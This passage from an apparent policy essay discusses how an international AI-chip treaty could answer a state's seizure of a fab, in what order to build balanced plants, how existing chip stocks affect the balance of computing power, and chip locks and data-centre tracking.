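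Governments would have to be willing to carry out the response. Chip plants allow a milder first step than the one the 1946 consultants expected, in which other hosts seized the plants on their own territory. Members could stop sending parts and chemicals, suspend the seizer's share of output and, if the technology works as reported, switch off its EUV machines. They could also demand that the plant shut down until the dispute was over. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to check that a fab has stopped, so other governments could do much of the checking even if the host kept inspectors out.

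A country that seizes a plant must not be able to veto the collective response. The draft treaty on superintelligence requires every active decision of its Executive Council to be unanimous, so China or the United States could block the response to a seizure it had carried out, much as the Security Council veto would have allowed in 1946. The treaty partly avoids this problem by letting the two governments verify and enforce compliance separately.

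### Which plants to build first

Getting to five equal fabs would take years even if everyone agreed. If Taiwan now has 80 of the world's 100 units of capacity and closes nothing, its share falls to 20 percent only when the world has 400 units. Even if world capacity grew by 25 percent a year and all the growth went elsewhere, this would take a little over six years. The alternative is to close or move fabs in Taiwan during a chip shortage.

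Building the plants in some orders is much more dangerous than in others. The table starts with one plant, in Taiwan, and adds equal plants elsewhere, ignoring the smaller capacity that already exists outside Taiwan. In each cell, the figure before the slash is what the United States and its allies would have with Taiwan's plant, and the figure after it is what China would have if it took that plant.

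| Plants open | United States, Europe, neutral state, then China | Neutral state, then the United States and China together, then Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 100% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| 3 | 100% / 33% | – |
| 4 | 75% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
| 5 | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |

American negotiators would probably prefer the order in the left column, but it repeats the pattern that Gromyko attacked in 1948, with the other side's security coming last. Starting with the neutral state keeps the camps equal until the European plant opens. Stopping at four plants would avoid giving the American camp its lead. Either side could still reach half the world's capacity by controlling Taiwan, though China would have to use force to gain that control.

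So that the American and Chinese plants open together, each could receive its EUV machines in batches, with neither getting its next batch until both had installed the last. This would also give each government a reason to delay the other's construction, so the treaty would need a deadline after which the side that is on schedule could go ahead.

Supervision would at least involve few sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs needed for AI chip production at fewer than 20. Five very large plants would be easier to supervise, though a shutdown at any one of them would cut production more.

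### Chips that already exist

Distributing plants equally would not distribute computing power equally, because finished chips keep working after production stops. Epoch AI could attribute only about 5.5 percent of the world's stock to China. A government that seized data centres could use their chips at once, without waiting for a fab to make new ones.

Suppose a country has a share *k* of the world's existing chips and seizes a plant with a share *s* of production. If *g* is a year's output divided by the existing stock, its share of all chips after *t* years is

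(*k* + *sgt*) / (1 + *gt*).

At the late-2025 rate, *g* was about 0.75. The table assumes that the seizer takes one of five equal fabs (so *s* is 20 percent), that every plant keeps running, and that no chips wear out. Its figures are the seizer's computing power divided by everyone else's.

| Time after the seizure | Country with half of existing chips | Country with 5.5% of existing chips |
|---|---|---|
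| At once | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 1 year | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 2 years | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forethought's plan would give the United States half of its project's data centres. A country that started with half the world's chips would have as many as everyone else combined, and balancing the plants would reduce that advantage only gradually. After two years, the country would still have nearly twice the relative power that its fab alone would give it. China, even with a fab as large as anyone's, would still be well short of an equal position by then. It could reasonably argue that a treaty balancing only plants would preserve an American lead for years.

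The faster chips become obsolete, the less the existing stock matters. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them within years or even months. If so, control of the plants soon matters more than control of old chips. To slow AI down, the draft treaty on superintelligence would ban research into better AI chips and ways of making them. Existing chips would then stay competitive until they wore out, which would make the stock more important.

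The 1946 plan would have kept dangerous stocks small and denatured, but nobody would buy AI chips that could not readily be used. The nearest substitute for denaturing is a lock built into the chip. Belfield describes a co-processor that needs regular signed approval from another party, without which the chip slows down or stops. The draft treaty would let its council remotely disable chips whose use it could not verify. Its drafters cite an estimate that locks able to resist a capable government might take two to five years to develop, and most existing chips have no such lock.

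Locks that let every founding member shut down every data centre would also let one angry government turn off AI services that hospitals and banks in all the other countries depend on. Requiring several members to agree to a shutdown would reduce that danger, but a seizer's allies could then more easily protect it by refusing to agree.

A treaty could balance data centres as well as fabs by limiting how many chips each country and alliance may host. That requires knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could locate only about 15 percent of the total in particular facilities. Epoch AI had looked only for large facilities. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller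 ones. An authority that owned the fabs could record where every new chip went, so it would know where more of the stock was as old chips wore out, but for the first few years it would have to balance the plants without knowing where many of the existing chips were.
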